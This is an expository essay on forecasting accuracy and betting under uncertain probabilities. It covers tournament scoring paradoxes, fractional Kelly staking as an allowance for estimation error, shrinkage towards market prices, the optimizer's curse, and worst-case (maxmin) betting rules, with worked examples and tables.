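Every pair of contestants in a prediction tournament is, in effect, making the friends' bet on every question, which is why their scores can reveal who estimates better although nobody knows the true probabilities. To estimate the difference between their squared RMS errors, one divides the difference between their total scores by the number of questions, n. (The draft by Aldous and Bruss divides by the square root of n, which is a slip.)

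But luck affects the result of a single bet much more than skill does. In the bet at 0.25 with a true probability of 0.27, A gains 1 dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 22 dollars. She would have to make about 490 such bets before her expected total gain equaled one standard deviation of the total.

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated tournaments of 100 questions, ten at each true probability from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. A contestant with an RMS error of σ stated the true probability plus or minus σ, with the sign chosen at random. The table gives the chance that the more accurate of two contestants gets the better score.

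| RMS error of the better forecaster | Rival's error 0.05 larger | Rival's error 0.10 larger | Rival's error 0.15 larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 87% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.10 | 78% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 76% | 92% | 97% |

The chance depends mainly on the gap between the two errors and hardly on their level. A gap of 0.05 produces a larger difference in squared error between poor forecasters than between good ones, which makes it easier to detect. But poor forecasters also disagree more with each other, which increases the effect of luck, and the two effects roughly cancel.

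These are decent odds for a contest between two people, but the winner of a large tournament may not be one of the best forecasters. Aldous found that when 300 contestants had RMS errors evenly spread from 0 to 0.30, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won.

The explanation is easiest to see when all 100 true probabilities are 0.50. A perfect forecaster says 0.50 every time and scores exactly 25. A contestant who says 0.40 or 0.60 at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so about 15 out of 100 such contestants will beat the perfect forecaster. The near-perfect forecasters all give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score, while the less accurate ones give more varied answers, and a few of them happen to err towards what actually occurred.

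The paradox weakens if no contestant is close to perfect. With errors between 0.15 and 0.45, the more accurate contestants win more often than the less accurate, though not as reliably as one would guess. Aldous also assumed that contestants err independently. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their forecasts vary less than the simulated ones, and the simulation probably overstates how often a mediocre forecaster wins. Repeated success is better evidence of skill than a single win. In US government-sponsored tournaments, the organisers put each year's top performers into elite teams, and these "superforecasters" stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, which is hard to explain by luck.

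MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, calculates how long a tournament must be to identify the better forecaster. A forecaster who is always off by 0.10 on even-chance events beats a perfect one 16 percent of the time over 100 questions and 2 percent of the time over 400. For two real forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 0.10, MacKay suggests treating the winner as better only if their average scores over 100 questions differ by more than 0.02. By a similar standard, MacKay's own victory in a mathematics department's tournament on the 2010 football World Cup was probably luck. MacKay won by 0.002 over 64 matches, and the runner-up had copied the bookmakers' odds.

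A prize for the winner also undermines honesty. The friends' bet rewards honesty because the payment is proportional to the difference in scores, but a prize depends only on who comes first. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* models this kind of contest and finds that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should usually exaggerate her probabilities towards 0 or 1. Someone in the lead has an incentive to be more cautious instead. With a few matches to go in 2010, MacKay switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead, and noticed that they were almost the same as the bookmakers' and therefore as the runner-up's.

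### Where the principle fails

Squared error is a poor guide when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose a town can spend 5,000 dollars to prevent flood damage of 1 million dollars. It should do so if the probability of a flood is above 0.005. If the true probability is 0.01 and the town believes it is 0.001, it saves the 5,000 dollars and takes on an expected loss of 10,000. Yet the mistake adds only 0.000081 to the expected Brier score, the same as saying 0.509 when the true probability is 0.50. *GenCast* (2023), which introduces a machine-learning system for weather forecasting, criticizes the Brier score for giving much of its weight to users who would act only at fairly high probabilities, when preparing for extreme weather is often worthwhile at low ones.

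The logarithmic score is much more sensitive here. For small errors its expected penalty is about

(p̂ − p)²/(2p(1 − p)),

which is still a square, but with a multiplier that grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The square itself then breaks down once the error is about as large as the probability. For the town's mistake this formula gives 0.004, while the exact penalty is 0.014. That is nearly 90 times the penalty for saying 0.509 instead of 0.50. A forecaster who says 0 about something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. The long-run growth rate of a Kelly bettor's wealth depends on the same score, so for her this is more than a matter of bookkeeping.

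The principle also fails near a critical value at which a system's behaviour changes. In the simplest model of an epidemic, each infected person infects R others on average. Starting from 100 cases, 50 rounds of infection leave about 8 new cases per round if R is 0.95, and about 1,150 if R is 1.05. An error of 0.10 in R can therefore mean mistaking a growing outbreak for one that will die out. The couple's choice also has a critical value, but the two venues are worth the same at that point, so a slight misjudgment matters little. In the epidemic, the expected total number of infections rises without limit as R approaches 1 from below, so the payoff is not smooth there. More data may not resolve the uncertainty in time. Aldous and Bruss cite a finding by Mario Castro and colleagues, from work on the Covid-19 pandemic, that even complete knowledge of an epidemic up to the start of a lockdown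 could not determine whether the lockdown would control it.

The third exception is a duel. Two opponents walk towards each other, each with a single shot. If one fires and misses, the other can walk up and win for certain. At a distance of x paces, a duellist with accuracy ρ hits with probability ρ/x. A duellist who fires first wins if the shot hits, and one who lets the opponent fire first wins if the opponent misses. These two choices give the same chance of winning when the duellists' chances of hitting add up to 1, which happens at a distance equal to the sum of their accuracies. If both have an accuracy of 10, both should fire at 20 paces, and each wins half the time.

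Now suppose A knows her own accuracy but overestimates B's as 12. She fires at 22 paces and wins with probability 10/22, or 45.5 percent, which is 4.5 percentage points lower than if she had made no error. If she overestimates it as 14, she fires at 24 paces and the reduction is 8.3 points. Doubling the error nearly doubles the reduction, whereas under the error-squared principle it would quadruple. If she underestimates B's accuracy, her chance of winning stays at 50 percent, because B, who has made no mistake, fires first at 20 paces and misses half the time.

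Aldous and Bruss attribute this first-order effect to the rather arbitrary way they set up the model. The more direct reason is that A's chance of winning has a kink at her best action. It falls steadily if she fires too early and stays level if she plans to fire too late, whereas the general argument requires the curve to be flat on both sides. When both duellists misjudge each other by similar amounts, the errors help the worse shot, because whoever fires first has usually fired too early, and the better shot loses more by doing so. For the same reason, A would like B to think she is a better shot than she is.

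## Betting less to allow for error

A bettor with a real edge can still lose money if she overestimates it. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a coin that lands tails 40 percent of the time. The bookmaker puts tails at 35 percent and adds a margin, so a contract that pays 1 dollar on tails costs about 0.368 dollars. The bettor puts tails at 45 percent. She is right to buy, but she expects to gain 0.082 dollars per contract when the true figure is 0.032. Under the Kelly rule she stakes 12.9 percent of her wealth on each toss, when the correct stake is 5 percent. After 100 tosses she will typically have lost about a quarter of her money. With stakes half as large she would typically have gained 21 percent, close to the 24 percent from the correct stakes.

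Many gamblers stake half the Kelly amount, as Metel (2017) notes in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, and this is the best-known version of fractional Kelly. When edges are small, a bettor who stakes c times the Kelly amount gets c(2 − c) times the maximum growth rate, so half Kelly keeps three quarters of it. According to the Tinbergen Institute, a Dutch graduate school, half Kelly also raises the chance of doubling one's money before halving it from about 0.67 under full Kelly to 0.89. Staking three tenths of the Kelly amount raises that chance to 0.98 and keeps about half the growth.

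These figures are for a bettor who knows the probability, so they reflect only her taste for risk. It is harder to say whether doubt about the estimate is another reason to bet less.

### Growth when the edge is misjudged

Aldous and Bruss study this for bets at even odds on an event with probability p = 0.5 + δ. A bettor who stakes a fraction a of her wealth has an expected log growth of

(0.5 + δ) ln(1 + a) + (0.5 − δ) ln(1 − a).

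For small a, ln(1 + a) is about a − a²/2 and ln(1 − a) is about −a − a²/2, so the growth is about

2aδ − a²/2.

It is highest at a = 2δ, where it equals 2δ².

Now suppose she perceives δ + ξ instead of δ, where ξ is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. She stakes 2(δ + ξ) if this is positive and nothing otherwise. Putting her stake into the formula gives

4δ(δ + ξ) − 2(δ + ξ)² = 2(δ² − ξ²)

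when she bets, and zero when she does not. Write Φ and φ for the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard normal variable. She bets with probability Φ(δ/σ), and the cases in which she bets contribute σ²[Φ(δ/σ) − (δ/σ)φ(δ/σ)] to the average of ξ². Her average growth is therefore

2(δ² − σ²)Φ(δ/σ) + 2σδφ(δ/σ).

If σ is small compared with δ, this is nearly 2(δ² − σ²), and the loss again grows with the square of the error. But an edge is usually small, so even a small error in the probability can be as large as the edge. The growth becomes negative once σ exceeds about 1.19δ. For example, a bettor with a true edge of 0.02 loses money in the long run if her typical error is 0.024.

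This is the growth that Aldous and Bruss found hard to improve. The simplest attempt is to multiply every stake by a constant k. If one ignores the cases where she makes no bet, the average growth becomes

4kδ² − 2k²(δ² + σ²),

which is highest at

k = δ²/(δ² + σ²).

The table includes the no-bet cases, which change the best k slightly. Growth is in units of δ².

| Error σ | Growth at full Kelly | Best k | Growth at best k | Growth at half Kelly |
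|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| δ/3 | 1.78 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| δ/2 | 1.52 | 0.80 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| δ | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 2δ | −2.74 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Aldous and Bruss are right about an accurate bettor. If her error is δ/3, the best k increases her growth by about 1 percent compared with full Kelly, while half Kelly reduces it by almost a fifth. If her error is as large as her edge, the best k multiplies her growth by 2.5. With an error this large and a δ of 0.06, 100 bets typically multiply her wealth by 1.19 at full Kelly and by 1.55 at the best k, compared with 2.05 if she made no error.

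Shrinking helps because it makes her stakes less erratic. Her growth falls short of 2δ² by half the squared distance between her stake and the correct one, and that squared distance averages

4[(1 − k)²δ² + k²σ²].

The first term is the loss from betting too little on average, and the second is the loss from random error. Lowering k slightly from 1 barely changes the first term but immediately reduces the second, so a little shrinkage always helps in this model.

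The best k depends on δ, which the bettor does not know. She could substitute her perceived edge, but she would then shrink her bet least when error had inflated that edge most. When σ equals δ, this method yields only about 0.62δ² in this model, compared with 0.48δ² at full Kelly and 1.22δ² at the best constant k. This may be partly why Aldous and Bruss found improvement difficult. To choose a good constant, she needs other information about how large her true edges usually are.

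Another of their models has an agent for whom an allowance clearly pays. A bookmaker faces gamblers whose estimates are evenly spread within a distance L of the true probability. A bookmaker who knows that probability earns most by selling contracts at L/3 above it and buying them at L/3 below it. If the bookmaker's estimate has an RMS error of σ, the best distance on each side is

(2L − √(L² − 9σ²))/3.

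With L = 0.15 and σ = 0.03, the distance grows from 0.05 to 0.06. The bookmaker does less business at the wider prices but needs the protection, since gamblers buy most when the bookmaker's estimate is too low and sell most when it is too high. The model puts the bookmaker at a disadvantage by assuming that the gamblers are right on average. A bookmaker who knew that would do better to copy their average estimate.

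### Baker and McHale's shrinkage factor

Baker and McHale's *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (2013) uses the exact logarithm and allows any odds. It fixes the true probability, lets the bettor's estimates scatter around it, and finds the k that gives the highest average growth. Morse's *Fractional Kelly* recomputes one of its examples, in which the odds are even and the true probability is 0.70, so the correct stake is 40 percent of wealth. The estimates follow a beta distribution, which keeps them between 0 and 1. The best stake is nearly full Kelly when the estimates' standard deviation is 0.05, and about half Kelly when it is 0.20. The formula for even odds gives almost the same answers, with k at 0.94 and 0.50.

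For other prices the approximate formula becomes

k = (p − r)²/((p − r)² + σ²),

the squared edge divided by the sum of the squared edge and the squared error. Baker and McHale also prove that full Kelly is never the best choice in their model, as long as the bettor can take either side of the bet. They tested several estimates of the shrinkage factor in a simulation and on tennis betting data, and in both the shrunken bets did better than full Kelly bets on the raw estimates.

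Overestimating an edge reduces log growth more than underestimating it by the same amount, which is another reason for caution. This difference appears in the exact logarithm but not in the approximation 2aδ − a²/2. In the example with a true probability of 0.70, a bettor who estimates 0.80 stakes 60 percent of her wealth and loses 0.028 of log growth per bet, while one who estimates 0.60 stakes 20 percent and loses 0.022.

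### Correcting the estimate or the bet

Baker and McHale advise a bettor to bet less when she is less sure, which seems to contradict the earlier argument that only the mean of her belief matters.

Baker and McHale fix the true probability and average over the estimates the bettor might have made, whereas a Bayesian averages over the true probabilities that might lie behind the estimate she has. If p̂ is already the mean of her belief given everything she knows, then at even odds her expected growth from staking k times the Kelly amount is proportional to 2k − k², which is highest at k = 1. She expects less growth than someone who knows the true probability, but she cannot make up any of the difference by betting less. Morse has a related concern that Baker and McHale's method seems neither fully Bayesian nor fully frequentist.

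A bettor's first estimate often differs from the mean of her belief. Suppose she looks at many contracts whose true edges scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, and her errors also have a standard deviation of 0.03. When she perceives an edge of 0.06, about half of it is error on average, so the mean of her belief should be an edge of 0.03. She can lower her estimate to 0.03 and bet full Kelly, or keep it at 0.06 and bet half Kelly, and the stake will be the same. If she does both, she stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount for her first estimate, which is half of what she should stake, and she gives up a quarter of the growth available to her.

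Rising and Wyner (2012), in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, prove this equivalence for investors, using a quadratic approximation to log utility. If an investor estimates each asset's average return from past data and then shrinks the estimates some fraction of the way towards the risk-free interest rate, her full Kelly portfolio is the same as a fractional Kelly portfolio based on the original estimates. With a single asset, their formula for the best amount of shrinkage reduces to the same ratio, squared edge divided by the sum of squared edge and squared error.

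They also argue that fractional Kelly succeeds in practice because it reduces estimation error rather than risk. In 1,000 simulated trials with 25 randomly chosen stocks, they compared two investors. The first shrank her estimates of the average returns but had to estimate from data how the stocks varied together. The second knew how the stocks varied together but used unshrunken averages. The first lost far less growth. The experiment shows that errors in estimated average returns reduce growth substantially and that shrinkage reduces those errors. It doesn't test whether halving every bet would have worked as well, because the first investor used the data to decide how much to shrink her estimates.

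A bettor can check whether her estimates still need correcting by grouping her past bets by perceived edge and comparing that edge with what they earned. If contracts on which she saw an edge of 6 cents earned 3 cents on average, she should halve her edges or her bets. If they earned 6 cents, her estimates need no further shrinkage, and her only remaining reason to bet less is a dislike of risk. Checking calibration over all her forecasts is not enough. If the true probabilities range from 0.10 to 0.90, an error of 0.03 is small enough that she will look well calibrated, but it can be as large as her typical edge.

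In *Modified Kelly Criteria*, Chu, Wu and Swartz treat the probability of winning as unknown and often overestimated. They find that the best fraction to bet depends markedly on the loss function, the penalty for a wrong stake, but it was smaller than the Kelly fraction in every case they studied. A bettor who cares only about log wealth should be careful about adopting such a fraction, because if her p̂ is already the mean of her belief, a smaller stake can only reflect some other goal.

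*Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner, 2017) argues the opposite, that Kelly bettors can stake too little. It considers a gamble that nearly always wins the amount staked but occasionally loses 100 times that amount. A Kelly bettor who knows about the possible loss never stakes more than 1 percent of her wealth, however rare the loss. If the loss has a probability of 0.001, there is a 95 percent chance that 50 past results are all wins, and a trader who took those results at face value would stake everything. Hsieh and colleagues regard this as an opportunity that the theory makes people miss. But the first loss would bankrupt her, and the chance of at least one loss in 1,000 such gambles is 63 percent. The example is better evidence of the danger of putting a raw estimate into the Kelly formula than of Kelly betting being too conservative.

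### Picking the bets that look best

A bettor who picks the contract that looks best tends to overestimate it, even if her errors average zero. Suppose she examines ten contracts, all correctly priced, and her probability estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The contract that looks best will appear to have an edge of 0.077 on average, although its true edge is zero. If it costs 0.40 dollars and she follows the Kelly rule, she will stake about 13 percent of her wealth on it, when the correct stake is zero.

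Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to get 0.85 less than the estimate.

The disappointment shrinks when some options really are better than others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they explain that an error in their simulation had made it look too small. When the true values are 1 apart, for instance 0, 1 and 2, the average disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original article. When they are 2 apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05, even though the person picks the best option 92 percent of the time.

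Their remedy is the Bayesian correction described above. She treats the options as members of one population and moves every estimate towards the population's average, and further if the estimates are noisy. Each corrected estimate is then the mean of her belief about that option, whether or not she picks it. The ten correctly priced contracts all have a true edge of zero, so the correction removes the whole perceived edge and she does not bet. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, mentions another article that used the same kind of analysis, published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

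People who search for betting or trading strategies face the same problem on a larger scale, because they may test hundreds of rules on the same past data and keep the best one. *The Axiomatic Trader* (Li, 2026) treats each test as using up part of a limited budget of information, which grows with the amount of data and with how predictable returns could possibly be. A trader who has used a share ϰ of the budget should stake at most 1/(1 + ϰ) of the Kelly amount, so her limit falls from full Kelly when she has used none of the budget to half Kelly when she has used it all. With 1,000 effectively independent observations, she can test about 150 strategies if the best possible rule would have an average return of one tenth of its standard deviation per period. She can't observe the best possible rule's ratio of average return to standard deviation, so she must declare a value for it, and a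 more optimistic value gives her a larger budget.

### The price as a prior

Shrinking an estimate requires something to shrink it towards. At a racetrack or in a prediction market, the obvious choice is the price, which already reflects what other bettors know. Morse points out that fractional Kelly then has a simple interpretation. Suppose a bettor gives weight k to her own estimate and 1 − k to the price, so that she arrives at

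kp̂ + (1 − k)r.

If a bettor averages her estimate p̂ with the market price r, giving her own estimate weight k, her edge becomes k(p̂ − r), and her full Kelly stake is k times what it would be on her original estimate. For example, with 1,000 dollars, an estimate of 0.50, a price of 0.40 and equal weights, her blended estimate is 0.45 and she stakes 83 dollars instead of 167.

The weights should depend on who is more accurate. If her errors have a standard deviation of σ, the price's errors have a standard deviation of s, and the two are independent, the best weight on her own estimate is

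k = s²/(s² + σ²).

This is the same as the earlier shrinkage formula, since the true edge p − r is the error in the price. A bettor who is as accurate as the market should stake half the Kelly amount. If the market's typical error is 0.03 and a bettor's is 0.06, her estimate gets a weight of one fifth, and she should stake a fifth of the Kelly amount.

Assuming independent errors makes her estimate look more useful than it is, since she and the other bettors read the same news. If her errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the price, the same bettor should give her own estimate no weight and make no bet. Her estimate then contains the market's errors plus some of her own, so she can't use it to find where the price is wrong.

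*Never go full Kelly* (SimonM, 2021) recommends reducing the Kelly fraction once for uncertainty about the probability and again for information reflected in the market price or held by the other party. The two reductions overlap. A bettor who blends her estimate with the price, using weights that reflect her error, has already allowed for both.

Bookmakers' odds can be a very good starting point for estimating probabilities. Milas (2022), in *A simulation study of the Kelly betting criterion*, collected bookmakers' average odds for 55,659 men's professional tennis matches between 2001 and 2021 and removed the bookmakers' margin from them. Players with implied probabilities between 55 and 60 percent averaged 57.6 percent and won 57.5 percent of their matches. Those between 25 and 30 percent averaged 27.5 percent and won 26.0 percent. A bettor who disagrees with such a price by ten percentage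 points should suspect her own estimate first. She also has to beat the margin. Staking one unit on every favourite would have lost about 4 percent of the money staked, and doing the same on every underdog would have lost about 13 percent.

William Benter bet on horse races in Hong Kong using a computer model. In *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, Benter (2008) describes how to combine the model's probabilities with those implied by the public's odds, and reports five years of profitable betting. The method, a type of logit model, adds weighted logarithms of the two probabilities for each horse, then converts the sums back into probabilities that total 1 across the race. With weights of one half each, a model probability of 0.50 and a public probability of 0.40 combine to 0.449 in a two-horse race, almost the plain average. The bettor can choose the weights that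 would have predicted past races best. This solves the problem faced by the bettor who knew only her perceived edge, because data from many races can be used to determine how far to trust the model.

Benter also staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount, according to Metel. Ordinary estimation error was a weaker reason for doing so after he had combined his estimates with the public's odds. Errors in the fitted weights, a long search for the best version of the model, or a wish to avoid large losses could still justify a smaller bet. Benter's profits show that the whole system worked, but not how much the fractional stakes contributed.

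### Tests on races and matches

Metel compared several betting rules on 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse from 2002 to 2016. The probabilities came from a logit model that used each horse's age, sex, starting position and carried weight, the previous season's wins by the horse and the people connected with it, and the probability implied by the final odds. Metel randomly divided the races into five sets of 1,200. He fitted the model and simulated the betting on each set, starting with a wealth of 500, and then averaged the results.

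The "robust" rules in the table allow for errors in the fitted model. A bettor following them chooses the bets that maximize a lower bound on expected log wealth, and the bound must hold with a probability of at least 90 or 99 percent.

| Rule | Final wealth | Races bet on | Average bet | Profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 1,038 | 493 | 12.60 | 0.09 |
| Full Kelly on mean probabilities | 1,044 | 502 | 12.90 | 0.08 |
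| Half Kelly | 743 | 493 | 5.39 | 0.09 |
| Robust, 90 percent | 1,087 | 294 | 18.46 | 0.11 |
| Robust, 99 percent | 1,244 | 250 | 21.08 | 0.14 |

The second rule, the one that follows from the argument about means, averages each horse's probability over the uncertainty in the fitted model before applying the Kelly formula. This changed the probabilities by only 0.0012 on average, so it made almost no difference to final wealth.

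Half Kelly came last, ending at 743. If the probabilities were right, it should have earned less than full Kelly, but the three-quarters rule would have put it near 865. Full Kelly's bets were evidently not too large for these races. One likely reason is that the model already included the public's odds, which pulled its estimates towards the price, so halving the bets corrected for error a second time. The robust rules instead skipped about half of the races on which full Kelly bet and staked more on the others. The strictest version earned roughly 14 cents per dollar staked, compared with 9 for full Kelly.

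This is encouraging for bettors who want to guard against error, but the evidence is thin. Metel reports averages over five simulations without saying how much they varied, and does not mention setting any races aside for testing. If Metel fitted the model to the same races used in the simulations, the model's errors were smaller than a real bettor's would be, and full Kelly looked safer than it is. The simulated bettor also saw the final odds before betting, and its bets did not change them.

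Uhrín and colleagues tested a wider range of betting rules on horse racing, basketball and soccer. They conclude that bettors need some way to control risk in practice, and that a version of fractional Kelly that adapts the fraction suits many settings very well. They also find that a bettor with a worse forecasting model can easily outperform one with a better model by using a better betting strategy. This agrees with the table for even odds, where an error as large as the edge reduces a full Kelly bettor's growth by three quarters and a smaller stake restores much of the lost growth.

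However, no fraction of the Kelly amount can help a bettor without an edge. Milas simulated an edge on the tennis matches by moving the bookmakers' probabilities slightly towards the actual results and adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.09 for evenly matched players. With a shift of 1 percent, a bettor who staked a tenth of the Kelly amount had a log return of 1.6 at the bookmakers' average odds and 21.2 at the best odds on offer. Without the shift, the same bettor lost money even at the best odds.

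## Betting on the worst case in a range of probabilities

A bettor who shrinks her estimate towards the price still ends up with a single probability. Some decision theorists think that thin evidence doesn't support a single probability. They would let her keep a set of probabilities, called a credal set, and judge each bet by the probability in the set least favourable to it.

Suppose an event has happened in 55 of 100 similar cases. A Bayesian with no strong prior opinion gets a posterior mean of about 0.55 and puts it into the Kelly formula. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.65. An agent who judges by the worst case treats every probability in that range as possible, so she values a bet on the event as if its probability were 0.45 and a bet against it as if its probability were 0.65.

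### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this idea its standard form. Each distribution P in the agent's credal set C gives an action f some expected utility. The agent takes the lowest of these figures as the action's value,

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

and picks the action with the highest value. Their explanation of Ellsberg's unknown urn is that the person "has too little information to form a prior". She therefore considers a set of priors, and because she dislikes uncertainty she looks at the minimum. If her probabilities for red range from 0.40 to 0.60, she values a bet on either colour like a 40 percent chance of the prize, so she prefers the other urn.

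Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms about preferences. Expected utility theory has an independence axiom, which says that if you prefer f to g, you also prefer a lottery between f and any third action h to the same lottery between g and h. They keep this axiom only for an h that has the same value whatever happens, because any other h might serve as a hedge. For example, if you draw a ball from the unknown urn and then toss a fair coin to settle whether you have bet on red or black, you win with a probability of exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. Another axiom says that if you are indifferent between two actions, you like a lottery between them at least as much as either one.

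These axioms and some standard conditions imply that she acts as if she had a utility function and a credal set and applied the maxmin rule. Her preferences also determine the set, unless she is indifferent between all actions. The theorem doesn't require the set to contain every probability that her evidence allows, which matters for one of the objections below.

The rule has a precursor in statistics, where Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 minimizing the largest possible expected loss when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their axioms imply Wald's criterion if C contains the distributions possible in a statistical problem.

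### The no-bet zone

If a contract pays $1 with probability p, buying it at price r gains p − r on average, and selling it gains r − p. The worst case is therefore the lowest probability in the range for a buyer and the highest for a seller. An agent whose range is 0.45 to 0.65 buys only below 0.45 and sells only above 0.65. At a price of 0.50, her average loss in the worst case would be 5 cents per contract if she bought and 15 cents if she sold, so she does neither.

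*Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio* (Dow and Werlang, 1992) applies this to an investor who divides her wealth between a safe asset and an uncertain one. There is a range of prices at which she neither buys the uncertain asset nor sells it short, while standard expected utility theory predicts exactly one such price. Dow and Werlang's 1988 working paper also shows that the range widens as she becomes more averse to uncertainty. Her probabilities are non-additive, which means that those for an event and its opposite can add up to less than 1. In the example they would be 0.45 and 0.35, and the missing 0.20 is the width of the no-bet zone.

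An agent with a single probability of 0.55 buys at least a few contracts at 0.54. Her expected gain is proportional to the size of her bet, but the harm from risk is roughly proportional to the square of the size, so the harm is negligible compared with the gain if the bet is small enough. Betting less doesn't make ambiguity negligible, because if the expected loss is 5 cents per contract at the worst probability in the range, it is 5 cents per contract for a bet of any size.

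Epstein and Schneider (2010), in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, derive the same result for an investor with logarithmic utility. If she is sure of an asset's expected return, she invests a share of her wealth equal to the expected excess return over the interest rate, divided by the variance. With an expected excess return of 4 percent and a variance of 0.04, she invests all her wealth. If she thinks the expected excess return could be anywhere from 1 to 7 percent, she invests a quarter of her wealth, and if the range is −1 to 9 percent, she invests nothing. If she were sure of the 4 percent, doubling the variance would halve her investment, and no finite variance would reduce it to zero.

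The zone depends on what the agent already has at stake. Suppose a shopkeeper will lose 300 dollars if a certain candidate wins. If she buys 300 contracts on the candidate, her wealth will be the same whoever wins. If her probability range is 0.45 to 0.65, she holds exactly 300 contracts at every price in that range, and an observer who didn't know about the shop would think she was betting on the candidate. Epstein and Schneider describe this more generally as inertia at positions that hedge ambiguity.

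No-bet zones can also stop a market from working. Two bettors with estimates of 0.55 and 0.60 will trade at any price in between. If they instead have ranges of 0.45 to 0.65 and 0.50 to 0.70, there is no price at which one wants to buy and the other wants to sell. According to Epstein and Schneider, economists have used this to explain why markets freeze when uncertainty rises.

### Kelly bets with a range of probabilities

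The maxmin rule gives the value of a bet of a given size. To choose the size, Sun and Boyd (2018), in *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling*, maximize the lowest expected log growth over all probabilities in the set. Because expected log wealth is linear in p, its minimum over a range from l to u is at l if the agent buys and at u if she sells. She therefore uses the ordinary Kelly formula with l when the price is below l and with u when the price is above u, and otherwise makes no bet. The table shows her stakes with 1,000 dollars and a range from 0.45 to 0.65, alongside those of an agent who uses the midpoint, 0.55. At the last two prices, all the bets are against the event.

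| Price | Kelly at the midpoint | Half Kelly at the midpoint | Worst-case Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 357 | 179 | 214 |
| 0.40 | 250 | 125 | 83 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 83 | 42 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 214 | 107 | 71 |

Write the range as p̂ − d to p̂ + d. When the edge is larger than d, the worst-case agent buys

κ(p̂ − r − d)

contracts, where κ is W/(r(1 − r)) as before. She subtracts a fixed amount from the edge, while fractional Kelly multiplies the edge by a fixed fraction. With d = 0.10, an edge of 0.25 shrinks by 40 percent, an edge of 0.15 by two thirds, and an edge of 0.05 disappears. Half Kelly halves all three.

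Which of these is better depends on where perceived edges come from. The Bayesian correction in the previous section multiplied the edge because it assumed that true edges and errors both follow a bell curve. If most prices are right and a few are badly wrong, a Bayesian shrinks small perceived edges by a larger proportion than big ones, as the worst-case rule does, but she still bets a little on the small ones. If the bettor is occasionally badly wrong, however, her largest perceived edges deserve the most suspicion, and the worst-case rule reduces those by the smallest proportion.

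The next table gives the expected log growth per bet at a price of 0.40.

| True probability | Kelly at the midpoint | Half Kelly at the midpoint | Worst-case Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.015 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 0.55 | 0.046 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| 0.65 | 0.106 | 0.065 | 0.046 |

Here half Kelly looks better, since it does almost as well at 0.45 and clearly better at 0.55 and 0.65. But the worst-case rule guarantees that her expected log growth is never negative as long as the true probability lies in the range, because she makes no bet whose minimum expected growth over that range is negative. Half Kelly doesn't guarantee this. At a price of 0.50 and a true probability of 0.45, its expected log growth is about -0.006 per bet.

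Sun and Boyd show how to compute the bets when there are many outcomes and the set has a more complicated shape. Their example is an imaginary race with 20 horses, in which the gambler bets on horses to finish first or second. The top two can be any of 190 pairs, and each pair's probability may differ from its estimate by up to 26 percent of that estimate. If the estimates are right, ordinary Kelly bets grow the gambler's wealth by 4.3 percent per race and the robust bets by 2.2 percent. With the least favourable probabilities for each set of bets, the ordinary bets lose 2.2 percent and the robust ones gain 0.7 percent. Sun and Boyd picked the 26 percent so that the ordinary bets would lose money in the worst case. The example shows how much growth the robust bets give up if the estimates are right, but it can't show whether real odds are uncertain enough to justify giving it up.

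### Giving weight to the best case

Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, surveys rules that are less pessimistic. One of them, α-maxmin, goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz and values an action at

α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility),

with α between 0 and 1. (Some authors attach α to the highest value instead.) The maxmin rule is the case α = 1.

When an agent buys contracts, the lowest value comes from l and the highest from u, so she acts as if the probability were αl + (1 − α)u. When she sells, she acts as if it were αu + (1 − α)l. With α = 0.75 and a range of 0.45 to 0.65, she buys as if the probability were 0.50 and sells as if it were 0.60. Her no-bet zone is half as wide as before, and her stake at a price of 0.40 is 167 dollars. Her bet size still has a kink at each end of the zone, because the probability she uses jumps from 0.50 to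 0.60 when she switches from buying to selling. At α = 0.5, both probabilities are 0.55, and she bets like an ordinary Kelly bettor with that probability. If α is below 0.5, she always bets, and she jumps from buying to selling near a price of 0.55.

α-maxmin can accommodate a pattern that the maxmin rule excludes. Hill reports that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two. Suppose an agent has α = 0.7 and thinks that any mixture of colours is possible, so that the probability of a given colour ranges from 0 to 1. She values a bet on the unknown urn like a 30 percent chance. This is worse than the 50 percent chance from a known urn with two colours, but better than the 10 percent chance from one with ten.

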